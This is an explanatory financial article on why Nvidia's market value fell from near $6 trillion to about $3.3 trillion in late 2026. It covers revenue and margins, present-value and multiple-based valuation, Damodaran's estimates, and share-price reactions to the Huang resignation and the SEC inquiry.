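# Nvidia's market value: why it rests on expected profit, and whether its lead in AI chips will last

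## Nvidia's business and the measures of a company's worth

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips developers use to train and run most of the world's AI systems. It started in California in 1993, and for most of its history it was best known to video game players, because its chips produced the games' graphics. On 6 October 2026 its shares were at a record high, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) put the company's value at close to $6 trillion. Two months later investors valued it at about $3.3 trillion, although Nvidia had reported the highest quarterly sales in its history in the meantime.

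Sales alone cannot explain the price of Nvidia's shares. A share entitles its owner to part of the company's future profit, so its price depends on how much profit investors expect and for how long. To understand the argument over Nvidia's worth, readers need to know what the company sells and a few accounting terms.

### What Nvidia sells, and who buys it

Nvidia's main product is the AI accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Its accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. An ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time, while a GPU performs thousands of similar calculations at once. That suits drawing millions of pixels, and it turned out to suit neural networks too, because running one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers.

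Nvidia now sells much of this hardware as complete machines. Its newest, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack-scale system, meaning that it connects 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own general-purpose processors in one cabinet so that software can treat them almost as a single accelerator. Nvidia also sells the networking gear that connects the cabinets, and it supplies CUDA, the programming platform that most AI developers use to write software for its chips.

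In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, the third of its fiscal year 2027, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Everything else, including gaming cards, brought in $8.2 billion, or 7%. A year earlier, total sales were $57.0 billion.

Nvidia's direct buyers are mostly companies that run data centres. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which reprints the company's announcement, lists Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius among those already running the new racks. Some of these firms use part of their capacity for their own AI products and rent out the rest. Anthropic, for example, gets its Nvidia capacity through cloud providers, so its spending reaches Nvidia indirectly. Nvidia has few very large buyers, and it can lose a lot of revenue if one of them changes its plans. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia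 Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) notes how concentrated its largest customers were in its last annual report.

Those customers use accelerators for two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model text, images or other data, and the machines repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers to improve the model's predictions. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks, and they must exchange results constantly, so the connections between chips matter nearly as much as the chips. In inference, the finished model runs for users. Each fragment of text it produces, called a token, requires another pass through those numbers, so the cost grows with use. A company doing inference cares above all about the cost per token, including hardware, buildings and power. Customers may find it easier to move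 one kind of work to a rival's chips than the other, so the split between them would be useful to know, but Nvidia does not publish it (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

Nvidia designs its chips but owns none of the factories that make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside each GPU. Other firms mount the chip and memory together, test the result and assemble the cabinets. The November announcement names several of these partners, including Amkor, Ibiden and Unimicron, in connection with plans to expand capacity. This arrangement spares Nvidia the cost of building chip plants, but Nvidia can grow only as fast as its suppliers do, and they can raise their prices.

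### One dollar of sales, down to the profit

Revenue is everything customers pay for the goods and services of the period. Take one average dollar of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter.

The first deduction is the cost of revenue, the direct cost of making what the company sold. For Nvidia, this is mainly wafers from TSMC, plus memory, packaging and assembly, and it took about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue. The remaining 75 cents is gross profit. Its share of revenue is the gross margin, which Nvidia reported as 74.8%.

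Gross margin can change for reasons that have little to do with the price of a chip. When a company is left with inventory it cannot sell, it books the loss as a cost. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the American government began to require a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to satisfy earlier export rules. It reported direct costs of $17.4 billion on revenue of $44.1 billion that quarter, a gross margin of about 61%. A year later, without such a charge, the margin was back at 75%.

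Operating expenses, which cover engineers' salaries, research, sales staff and administration, came to $9.2 billion in the October quarter, or 8 cents of each dollar of revenue. That is very little for a technology company, because Nvidia sells so many chips and pays to design each model only once. Operating expenses rose 57% over the year while revenue rose 103%.

The remaining 67 cents is operating profit (Nvidia calls it "operating income"), which totalled $77.5 billion. It measures what the business earns before taxes and before gains or losses on investments.

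Taxes and those other items took another 10 to 11 cents. The remaining 56 cents was net profit, or net income, which totaled $65.3 billion for the quarter. Net margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes, was therefore 56%.

Net profit can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to chips. In the previous quarter Nvidia made an operating profit of $63.7 billion and a net profit of $59.7 billion, a difference of only $4 billion. Tax alone would have been far more than that at the 16–18% rate Nvidia expects to pay this fiscal year, so about $8 billion must have come from outside the main business, most likely as gains on stakes in other companies. That is why net profit grew only 9% from one quarter to the next while operating profit grew 22%. Operating profit is therefore a better measure of how the chip business is doing.

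Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion this quarter, a gross margin of 71–72% and operating expenses of about $11 billion. At the middle of those ranges, operating profit would be roughly $82 billion, or 63 cents per dollar of revenue. But this quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Per week, sales would rise by about 4% from the previous quarter, while operating profit would fall by about 2%. On these numbers, a three-point drop in gross margin is enough to cancel the profit from billions of dollars of extra sales. Companies tend to forecast cautiously, though, and Nvidia may well do better.

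All these figures follow GAAP, the standard American accounting rules. Nvidia also publishes "non-GAAP" results that leave out certain items, though the two sets of results now differ very little. Blackwood notes that Nvidia has begun to count the cost of paying staff in shares in its non-GAAP results, so older non-GAAP figures are not directly comparable with newer ones.

A larger caveat is that the October figures come from an earnings announcement, and the full quarterly report, which carries the detailed accounts and the company's own list of risks, is late. Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, on 4 December that its internal controls over financial reporting had material weaknesses. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026), the company blamed senior managers who had failed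 to disclose personal relationships as its policies require, and it withdrew its auditor's earlier assurance about those controls. Nvidia says the weaknesses caused no misstatement in results it had already issued, but it is re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan for compliance with American export rules. The review also covers how Nvidia accounted for those shipments, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Nothing public so far suggests that the totals above are wrong by enough to matter here.

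### The price of the whole company

Market capitalisation, or market value, is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares. During trading on 4 December 2026, *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, reported a price of $136.81 and a market value of $3.30 trillion. The shares recovered slightly to close 8% down on the day, which put the market value at about $3.34 trillion.

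Nvidia's market value on a given day is the share price, set by the small fraction of shares that traded that day, multiplied by the total number of shares. It can therefore fall by hundreds of billions of dollars in an afternoon without any money leaving Nvidia's accounts.

Nvidia also buys back its own shares, which leaves fewer outstanding, so each remaining share gets a larger part of the profit. In the October quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends. Over the year net profit rose 105%, while profit per share rose 108%, to $2.70.

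To compare companies of different sizes, investors divide market value by something the company produces. The price-to-earnings ratio (P/E) divides it by yearly profit. For a company growing as fast as Nvidia, the ratio depends so heavily on which year's profit is used that it means very little unless the year is stated. Nvidia earned $4.90 a share in fiscal 2026, which ended in January, for a P/E of about 28 (Nvidia, 2026). If it earned its October-quarter profit in each of four quarters, it would make $261 billion a year, and the P/E would be about 13. Analysts often use a forecast of next year's profit and call the result a "forward" P/E.

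The price-to-sales ratio (P/S) divides market value by yearly revenue. Nvidia's revenue over its last four reported quarters was $361.7 billion, for a P/S of about 9; at the October quarter's pace it is about 7. The two ratios are tied together by the net margin:

P/S = P/E × net margin

With the October figures, a P/E of 13 multiplied by a net margin of 0.56 gives the P/S of about 7. A supermarket chain with the same P/E that keeps 2 cents of every dollar of sales as net profit would have a P/S of 0.26. Investors would be paying 28 times as much for a dollar of Nvidia's sales as for a dollar of the supermarket's, because Nvidia keeps 28 times as much of it as profit. If competition halved Nvidia's net margin while sales and the P/E stayed the same, its market value would also halve.

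Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Net profit | Market value at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $27.0bn | $4.4bn | about $0.5tn |
| 2024 | $60.9bn | $29.8bn | about $1.5tn |
| 2025 | $130.5bn | $72.9bn | about $3.5tn |
| 2026 | $215.9bn | $120.1bn | about $4.6tn |
| 2027, three quarters | $293.7bn | $125.0bn in the second and third quarters alone | about $3.3tn (4 December 2026) |

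From fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2026, revenue grew eightfold, while net profit grew about 27-fold because the net margin rose from 16% to 56%. Market value grew only about ninefold. In January 2023 investors were paying over $100 for each dollar of the past year's profit. That year's profit was poor, and a good part of the price was for expected future profit. Profit then grew to a level that hardly anyone had forecast.

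The last row shows the opposite. Nvidia has already sold more in three quarters than in all of fiscal 2026, and if it meets its forecast, full-year sales will be about $424 billion, nearly double the fiscal 2026 total. Yet the company is worth over a quarter less than it was in January. Deccan Chronicle described the valuation as close to its lowest in years even at the October peak, when the market value was near $6 trillion. Measured against the latest quarter's profit, the valuation has roughly halved since then. Some of the fall reflects the company's troubles in November and December. But a P/E of 13, for a business whose sales have just doubled, suggests that many investors doubt this level of profit will last.

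Much of that doubt concerns competitors, and the figure usually cited is Nvidia's share of the market for AI accelerators. At the start of 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, put it at somewhat over 60%, measured by computing power (the combined speed of the chips). Nvidia's share of revenue would probably be higher, because it charges a high price for each unit of speed and because Google and Amazon keep many of the accelerators they design for their own data centres. Its share of the number of chips would probably be lower, because one Nvidia GPU often does the work of more than one of the smaller custom designs. The estimate is also nearly a year old, and the market has roughly doubled since.

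Two questions remain. Which future profits are investors paying for when they value Nvidia at $3.3 trillion, and how much is each worth today? And will the sources of those profits, which are high prices, software, scarce supply and customers' willingness to spend, last long enough to justify that value?

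## How expected profit becomes a market value

Someone who buys a share today will get most of the money back years from now. To price the share, investors need to forecast that money and work out what a dollar in 2030 is worth today.

### The present-value formula

An investor who can earn 10% a year elsewhere at about the same risk will pay $100 today for $110 in a year, because her $100 would grow to $110 elsewhere. For $110 two years away she will pay $110/1.10², or about $91, and for $110 ten years away only about $42. The 10% is her discount rate, the yearly return she requires. It compensates her for waiting and for the chance that she never gets the money, so she applies a higher rate to a riskier company.

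A company pays its owners cash in many different years, as dividends and buybacks. If C₁ is the cash they expect in the first year, C₂ the cash in the second, and r the discount rate, the value V of the whole company is

V = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + C₃/(1+r)³ + …

An expected amount is the average of the possible amounts, weighted by their probabilities. If investors see an even chance that Nvidia's owners will collect $300 billion or $100 billion in some year, the expected amount for that year is $200 billion. A change in the odds changes Nvidia's market value even if its sales have not yet changed.

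Nobody can forecast every year separately, so a common shortcut is to let the cash grow at a steady rate g for ever. Each term in the sum then equals the one before it multiplied by q = (1+g)/(1+r). When g is smaller than r, q is below 1, and the series 1 + q + q² + … adds up to 1/(1−q). That gives

V = C₁/(1+r) × 1/(1−q) = C₁/(r−g)

When g is as large as r, the sum has no limit. No company can grow that fast forever, because it would eventually outgrow the economy it sells to.

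If a company could hand its owners all of its profit and still grow, C₁ would be next year's profit, E, and the formula would become V = E/(r−g). Dividing both sides by E gives a P/E of 1/(r−g). With a discount rate of 10%, a company is worth 10 times next year's profit if its profit never grows, 20 times if it grows 5% a year, and 50 times if it grows 8% a year.

### When profit can stand in for cash

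The formula uses cash flow, but investors mostly talk about profit, which often tracks a company's value better than one year's cash flow does. Liu, Nissim and Thomas (2007) give two examples in *Is Cash Flow King in Valuations*. When a company promises its staff deferred pay, it takes on a real cost that lowers its profit immediately but not its cash. When it buys inventory for cash, its profit doesn't change, because it has lost nothing of value, but its cash falls.

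Profit is a misleading guide to value when a company must reinvest part of its profit to grow. The economists Miller and Modigliani dealt with this in *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares* (1961), which took up the old dispute over whether dividends, cash flow or earnings are "what investors really capitalize when they buy shares". They argued that all three give the same value if one subtracts from future profits the money the company must invest to earn them. A low dividend therefore does owners no harm as long as the company earns the return they require on the money it keeps. Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* describes the paper as making essentially the same point as the pair's 1958 theorem, which holds that a company's value does not depend on how it finances itself.

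The correction is easy to put into the formula. Suppose each dollar a company reinvests adds R dollars to its yearly profit. To grow at rate g it must then reinvest the fraction g/R of its profit, and its owners get the rest:

V = E × (1 − g/R)/(r−g)

If R equals r, the growth rate cancels out and V is E/r, so growth that earns only what investors could get elsewhere adds nothing to the value of a share. If R is below r, growth makes the company worth less. With r at 10%, R at 8% and growth of 4% a year, V is about 8.3 times profit, compared with 10 times with no growth.

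For Nvidia, if E is $261 billion (the October quarter's pace) and the discount rate is 10%, E/r is $2.6 trillion. *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket* (Mawson, 2026) put the market value at $3.98 trillion on 24 November 2026, so on these assumptions about $1.4 trillion of the price was for growth at returns above 10%. By the close on 4 December, that part had shrunk to about $0.7 trillion. Both figures assume that the present profit lasts for ever, which is the most doubtful assumption.

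Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, estimated that Nvidia earned about 64% a year on its shareholders' money over five years (Damodaran (2025), in *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*). At that return, growth of 3–4% a year uses up only about 5% of profit, so E is a fair substitute for cash. New investments may earn less, though. In the October quarter Nvidia returned only 43 cents of each dollar of profit to shareholders, although it still has board approval to buy back another $227 billion of shares. Some of the money it keeps goes into other companies. Duprey (2026), in *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap*, counts nearly $50 billion invested in leading AI labs, and nobody knows yet what those stakes will earn.

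Duprey also notes that customers now take about 60 days to pay, up from 45. At the July quarter's pace, 15 more days is about $16 billion of sales that Nvidia had booked but not collected. The delay costs owners little if the customers eventually pay, but if they don't, Nvidia's reported profit was overstated.

The gains on stakes in other companies can cause a different error. They lifted the July quarter's profit, probably by $6–7 billion after tax. Someone who multiplied that quarter's profit by four, and then by a P/E of 15, would have added about $400 billion to Nvidia's value for a one-time gain worth at most about $7 billion.

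### What Nvidia's price implies

The link between P/S, P/E and net margin also follows from the present-value formula. Writing m for the net margin and substituting m × sales for E gives

P/S = m × (1 − g/R)/(r−g)

Sales do not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so another billion dollars of revenue raises a company's value only through the profit it brings. How much value that revenue adds depends on the margin, the cost of growing, the growth rate and the risk.

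At the October quarter's pace, Nvidia takes in $463 billion a year. Its market value of $3.98 trillion on 24 November was 8.6 times its annual sales and 15.2 times its annual profit at that pace.

The same formula also gives the growth rate that would justify a given price. Since V = E/(r−g), the growth rate is g = r − E/V. Profit of $261 billion is 6.6% of $3.98 trillion, so at a 10% discount rate the price fits profit that grows by 3.4% a year for ever. Damodaran expects the American economy to grow by about 4% a year before adjusting for inflation. On this reading, Nvidia, which has just doubled its sales, would grow more slowly than the economy from now on.

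Hardly anyone thinks Nvidia's profit will grow by only 3.4% next year, so that reading is too simple. Mawson reports that Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, which starts in February. Fiscal 2027 should end with sales of about $424 billion, so 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 sales to about $742 billion. At the lower margins Nvidia forecasts for this quarter, about 52 cents of each dollar would be left after tax, for a profit of about $385 billion. Analysts were already forecasting nearly the same profit by early November. Duprey gives their average forecast for fiscal 2028 as $15.91 a share, or about $384 billion.

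If profit starts at $385 billion, the $3.98 trillion price fits growth of only 0.3% a year after that, so profit would jump once and then stay almost flat for good. A gradual decline is a more natural assumption. Suppose profit peaks in fiscal 2028, falls by the same percentage in each of the next five years, and then grows by 3% a year. The table shows the rate of decline that matches each price, with a discount rate of 10% and all profit treated as cash for the owners.

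| | 24 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $3.98tn | $3.34tn |
| P/S at the October quarter's pace | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| P/E at the October quarter's pace | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| Endless growth that fits, starting from today's profit | 3.4% a year | 2.2% a year |
| Endless growth that fits, starting from $385bn in fiscal 2028 | 0.3% a year | −1.5% a year |
| Five-year decline that fits, starting from $385bn | about 5% a year | about 9% a year |

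A decline of 9% a year would reduce profit to about $237 billion by fiscal 2033, less than Nvidia earns now. The December price is therefore consistent with profit rising in 2027 and then falling by more than it rose.

We cannot tell from the price whether investors expect this particular path. Someone who required a return of 11.5% instead of 10% would also arrive at $3.34 trillion if they expected profit to reach $385 billion and stay there. Fear of falling profit and a general dislike of risk can both lower a share price, and the price alone is not enough to tell them apart.

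Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) pointed out that small changes to the growth rate and the discount rate can easily take a trillion dollars off Nvidia's calculated value. Starting from the figures that fit $3.98 trillion, raising the discount rate by one point and lowering the growth rate by one point takes off about $930 billion. Much of this sensitivity comes from profits in distant years. With 3.4% growth and a 10% discount rate, about 54% of the value comes from profits more than ten years away, and nobody can say who will be making AI chips then.

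Most investors use the forward P/E instead of the formula. In February 2026, Advisor Perspectives (2026) put Nvidia's at just under 22, about the same as that of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, and well below Nvidia's five-year average of 37. By early November, with the shares at $186.64, Duprey put it near 13. Dividing that price by the $15.91 forecast gives under 12, but forward P/Es depend on the twelve months and forecasts used, so figures from two sources seldom match exactly. At the 4 December close of about $138, the same forecast gives a P/E below 9.

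Nvidia's P/E also fell from the middle of 2023, while its shares were setting records, because profit was growing faster than the price (Fortune, 2024). This autumn, by contrast, the price fell even though analysts raised their fiscal 2028 forecasts by 24% in three months.

Duprey doesn't think his multiple of 13 makes the shares cheap, because the forecasts could be wrong. If expected profit dropped by 30% and the price stayed the same, the multiple would rise to 18, and a 40% drop would raise it to about 21. Even 21 is no higher than the average for large American companies in February. But investors would be unlikely to pay an average multiple for a company whose expected profit had just shrunk by 40%, so the price would probably fall as well.

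### Thin margins, and no profit at all

Large sales may support only a modest market value if profit margins are low. Damodaran calculated that a company with a 5% net margin, typical of the best discount retailers, would need more than $8 trillion in yearly sales to be worth $5 trillion, assuming it earned 10% on its shareholders' money. At its late-2025 margins, Nvidia could justify the same value with $483 billion in yearly sales.

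Besides having a thin margin, the retailer earns a low return on new investment, so it has to put 40% of its profit back into the business to grow 4% a year. Nvidia would have to put back about 6% for the same growth.

A company that loses money has no P/E, so investors quote its value as a multiple of sales. By Damodaran's figures, in late 2025 OpenAI was priced at $500 billion on revenue of $13 billion, or 38 times sales, and Anthropic at $350 billion on $7 billion, or 50 times. Both multiples are several times Nvidia's recent one, but that probably doesn't mean a dollar of sales is worth more to a company that loses money on it.

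The buyers were paying for profit that did not exist yet. If OpenAI's investors bought in at a valuation of $500 billion, wanted 12% a year and received no cash for ten years, the company would have to be worth about $1.55 trillion at the end. At a P/E of 20, it would then need a yearly profit of $78 billion. At a net margin of 25%, that would take sales of about $310 billion, or 24 times what they were. These assumptions are only illustrative, and a higher margin would reduce the sales needed, but under any assumptions the company has to make some profit eventually. In *AI's Winners, Losers and Wannabes*, Damodaran uses the term "the DUH proposition" for the rule that an asset needs positive cash flows at some time in its life to have value.

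Damodaran also objects that the market may be too small for every AI developer to reach the sales its investors expect, even if each expectation is plausible on its own. Looking at a single company's figures can't reveal this problem, which he calls the "big market delusion". In late 2025 he put the combined price of the main language-model businesses at $1.5 trillion or more, on combined revenue of under $100 billion.

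### Which measure explains share prices best

This is all theory, and investors might set prices some other way. Liu, Nissim and Thomas (2002), in *Equity Valuation Using Multiples*, tested it on American companies from 1982 to 1999. For each company, every April, they calculated how much investors were paying for a dollar of profit, sales, book value (what the accounts show as belonging to shareholders) and other measures at the other companies in its industry. They used each of these multiples to predict the company's share price, then compared the prediction with the real price. Their main sample had 19,879 observations, each covering one company in one year.

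The measure of success was the spread of the errors. A figure of 32% in the table means that the middle half of the errors fell within a band as wide as 32% of the share price, or roughly $16 either side for a $100 share.

| Multiple of | Width of the middle half of errors |
|---|---|
| Forecast profit, next five years added together | 31% |
| Forecast profit, two years ahead | 32% |
| Forecast profit, one year ahead | 35% |
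| Last year's profit, without one-off items | 44% |
| Last year's profit, with most one-off items left in | 52% |
| Book value | 60% |
| Sales | 74% |
| Cash flow from operations | 78% |

Forecast profit ranked first and actual profit second in almost every industry and in every year. Liu and colleagues rank sales last overall, although operating cash flow has a slightly wider spread by this measure. Comparing sales with the combined value of a company's shares and debt widened its spread to 90%, even though this should in theory be the better comparison, since lenders also have a claim on what the sales bring in.

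They also tried fuller present-value models, with a discount rate for each company and an assumption about the distant future. These did worse than a plain multiple of forecast profit. The assumption about the distant future was probably the reason, because adding up five years of forecasts worked very well, and discounting those five years first made almost no difference. This is a reason for caution about any formula that gets more than half of Nvidia's value from the years after 2036.

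Kim (2013), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Value*, objects that the comparison favoured multiples, because a multiple taken from other companies' share prices aims at the current share price, while a present-value model aims at what the share is really worth. The study by Liu and colleagues therefore shows what investors paid attention to, and those investors may have been wrong. Its sample also limits what it can show about AI companies. It excludes every company with a negative figure on any of its measures, which rules out loss-makers, and Liu and colleagues warn that it contains few young technology firms. Multiples don't suit Nvidia very well either, because they require similar companies for comparison, and no other chipmaker sells AI accelerators on anything like Nvidia's scale.

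### Damodaran's valuations of Nvidia

Damodaran has published valuations of Nvidia, with his inputs, since 2023, so readers can check how a careful present-value estimate did. He also owned shares, which he bought in 2018 for reasons he describes in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) as entirely unrelated to AI.

In June 2023, when Nvidia's market value had just passed $1 trillion, Damodaran (2023) assumed that its revenue would rise about tenfold to $267 billion in 2033. He assumed an operating margin of 40% from 2027 onwards, treating research spending as an investment spread over five years rather than an expense in the year it was spent. He also assumed that each dollar Nvidia invested would bring in $1.15 of sales. His discount rate started at 12.21%, the average for American chip companies, and fell to 8.85% as Nvidia matured. These assumptions gave a value of about $240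 a share, against a price of around $420 (The Irish Times, 2023). Adjusted for the ten-for-one share split of June 2024, those figures are $24 and $42.

He then ran a simulation that varied the inputs at random many times. Revenue in 2033 ranged from below $100 billion to above $600 billion, and the margin ranged from 30% to 50%. The market price was higher than about 95% of the resulting values. He thought a 50% margin was "pushing the limits of possibility" for a chip company, and he sold half of his shares.

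Nvidia's revenue over the past four quarters was $361.7 billion, so it passed his 2033 figure about seven years early. Its operating margin in the October quarter was 67%, above the highest value his simulation allowed. His biggest error was underestimating the size of the market. Forecasts at the time put all AI chip sales in 2030 at $200–300 billion, and Nvidia's data-centre business alone now brings in $430 billion a year. His arithmetic was sound and his growth assumption seemed generous at the time, but his range of possible outcomes was too narrow to include what happened, and changing the discount rate would not have fixed that.

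By September 2024 Damodaran had concluded that Nvidia could grow larger than he had thought, with higher and steadier margins. He now valued the stock at $87 a share, and its price of $106 was 22% higher.

In December 2025 he solved the formula with reinvestment for sales, to find how much revenue would justify a given market value. His slides, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, use a 9% discount rate for Nvidia and 4% growth for ever. With a 53% net margin and a 64% return on shareholders' money, a value of $5 trillion needs the $483 billion of sales mentioned above, if Nvidia reaches them immediately. If Nvidia takes five years to reach the required sales and pays out 2% of its value each year in the meantime, its value has to grow 7% a year for investors to earn their 9%, and the sales needed rise to $678 billion.

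Nvidia's market value at the time, $4.3 trillion, required about $590 billion by 2030, or growth of 26% a year. Damodaran judged this possible and plausible but not probable, because competition would squeeze both growth and margins. *Top Valuation Expert Says AI Market Needs 'Trillions In Revenue'* (Mishra, 2026) reported in January that Damodaran had sold the rest of his shares.

If Nvidia meets its forecast, its yearly sales will pass $590 billion in fiscal 2028, about two years ahead of that schedule. Yet the company is worth almost $1 trillion less than when he made his calculation, which assumed that Nvidia would keep its margins and go on growing at 4% after reaching the required revenue. Investors now seem more confident that Nvidia will reach that revenue than that it will sustain its margins and growth afterward.

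Damodaran's latest valuation came on 19 November 2026, a week after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned over undisclosed relationships (the board has since reinstated him). In *The Cost of Human Frailty* (2026), Damodaran asked what losing Huang would do to Nvidia's value and whether the market had overreacted. This time he valued Nvidia above its market price, at $4.8 trillion, or about $199 a share, when its market value was $3.52 trillion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*市值崩了2万亿，英伟达(NVDA.US)到底了吗？*, 2026).

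| Date | Damodaran's value per share | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $24 | $42 |
| September 2024 | $87 | $106 |
| November 2026 | about $199 | about $146 |

Share prices and values in the table are adjusted for the 2024 stock split. Over three and a half years, his estimate rose about eightfold, while the price rose 3.5-fold. Professional analysts were far more optimistic than he was. Their average price target in early November was $327 a share, according to Duprey.

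Damodaran said he had placed an order to buy at $140, about 30% below his estimate. The shares traded below $140 on 4 December, so if the order still stood, he is a shareholder again. A 30% cushion is generous for most companies, but his 2023 estimate was too low by much more than that, and anyone who bought then would have made a large profit.

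## What share-price moves show about expectations

Nvidia reports its sales four times a year, but its share price changes every few seconds while the market is open. When the price moves between reports, the present-value formula implies that investors have changed the profit they expect, the discount rate they apply, or both. The discount rate is the return on safe government bonds plus an extra return for taking risk, and only the bond return can be observed directly.

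Bad news about one company does not necessarily raise the extra return investors demand for risk. A scandal that might ruin a company lowers the average of its possible profits, and that alone makes the price fall. In standard finance theory, the discount rate should also rise only if investors cannot protect themselves by owning other shares. Owning other shares protects them when one company loses its chief executive, but not when AI spending collapses, because that would hurt much of what they own.

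### From the October record to the December fall

Nvidia's shares closed at a record of about $241 on 6 October 2026, a clear case of higher expected profit lifting the price. Its last quarterly results were already weeks old. 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026) gives two direct causes. Nvidia had forecast 70% sales growth for fiscal 2028, when the market had expected 45%, and its board had approved another $150 billion of share buybacks. Based on the fiscal 2027 sales analysts then expected, the higher growth rate meant about $100 billion of extra sales in fiscal 2028.

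| Close on | Latest news | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Higher growth forecast, larger buyback | about $241 | $5.8tn |
| 6 November | None about Huang yet | about $187 | $4.5tn |
| 12 November | Huang's resignation | $166.19 | $4.0tn |
| 19 November | Record results two days earlier | about $146 | $3.5tn |
| 20 November | Report of an SEC accounting inquiry | $125.53 | $3.0tn |
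| 23 November | Huang's return | about $165 | $4.0tn |
| 4 December | OpenAI's weak sales, Nvidia's late filing | about $139 | $3.3tn |

The prices marked "about" follow from reported percentage changes and weekly losses.

Nvidia lost about $1.3 trillion of market value between 6 October and 6 November, before the revelations about Huang. Its shares fell in each of those five weeks, and it published no results in that time. A large part of the autumn decline therefore can't be blamed on the scandal.

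On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would run the company for the time being. One of his undisclosed relationships was with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, which China denies. The shares opened 13% down, according to AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). They were down 14.3% at their lowest but closed down 4.3%. Nvidia's market value had fallen by about $600 billion at the low point and $180 billion at the close. Part of the news had leaked earlier, so the day's fall understates the full reaction. Over the week Nvidia lost $573 billion.

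Expected profit is the input most likely to have changed. Customers had not cancelled orders, and Nvidia said it expected its operations and product plans to continue without interruption. But Huang had unusual influence over what customers spend. In Mawson's report, Charu Chanana, a strategist at the investment platform Saxo, describes a worry that without him Nvidia might be less willing to help fund its own customers. If those customers could raise less money, they would buy fewer chips in later years.

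Nvidia reported results after the market closed on 17 November, with revenue up 103%. Two days later its shares were about 10% lower than at the end of the previous week. A share price responds to the difference between results and what investors expected, and they had expected sales to rise about 90% over the full year. The quarter still beat forecasts, so the results alone don't obviously explain the fall. But Nvidia also forecast a lower gross margin. The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company, and Nvidia's chairman told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall.

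The worst day came on 20 November, when Reuters reported that SEC staff were examining possible accounting problems. The shares fell 14%, cutting Nvidia's market value by almost $500 billion. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*, puts the week's loss at $901 billion, a record for any company.

Investors knew very little about the SEC's inquiry. *SEC examines Nvidia's accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reports that one source called it early-stage and said it might not lead to civil charges. Reuters and The New York Times could not establish which accounting issues the SEC was examining. Both pointed to a change in how Nvidia breaks down its revenue by country. Nvidia had begun to assign sales by the customer's headquarters instead of the billing address, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown. This change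 does not affect total revenue. The inquiry would matter much more to Nvidia's value if it showed that Nvidia had overstated its profit or relied on sales it could not legally repeat.

Under the formula, a market value of $3.5 trillion with expected profit of $261 billion a year would fall 14% if investors cut their profit forecasts by 14% for every future year. It would also fall 14% if they kept those forecasts but raised the discount rate by about 1.2 percentage points.

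An earlier SEC accounting inquiry, which Nvidia disclosed in February 2002, shows how hard it is to trace a fall in share price to one cause. Nvidia's shares fell 8% the next day and 81% within a year, and the SEC closed the case after 19 months without a fine. But the dot-com bust was under way, and Nvidia's net profit roughly halved in the fiscal year after the disclosure, even though its sales rose by more than a third.

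Huang returned on 23 November, and the shares closed 31% higher, adding almost $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value. *Wall Street Just Put a $1 Trillion Price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) treats the gain as the market's estimate of his worth. That is probably too high. If he were worth $1 trillion, Nvidia's value should have fallen by about as much when he left, but it fell by only a little over half that in the whole week of his resignation. Investors may also have concluded from news accompanying his return that harsh action against Nvidia had become less likely. The board said that information from senior government officials had given it confidence that he posed no national security risk, and President Trump claimed that a government investigation had cleared him.

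Other shares rose too. The S&P 500 gained about 4% that day, and Nvidia's own gain probably explains less than half of that. Chanana thought Huang's return might not justify higher profit forecasts but made cuts to them less likely. In the formula, a lower chance of cuts still raises expected profit.

Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, unchanged from two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target. News of Nvidia's late quarterly report came out the same day. Safe interest rates cannot explain the fall, because the yield on ten-year American government bonds dropped from 5.08% to 5.02%, which by itself would have raised Nvidia's calculated value by just under 1%.

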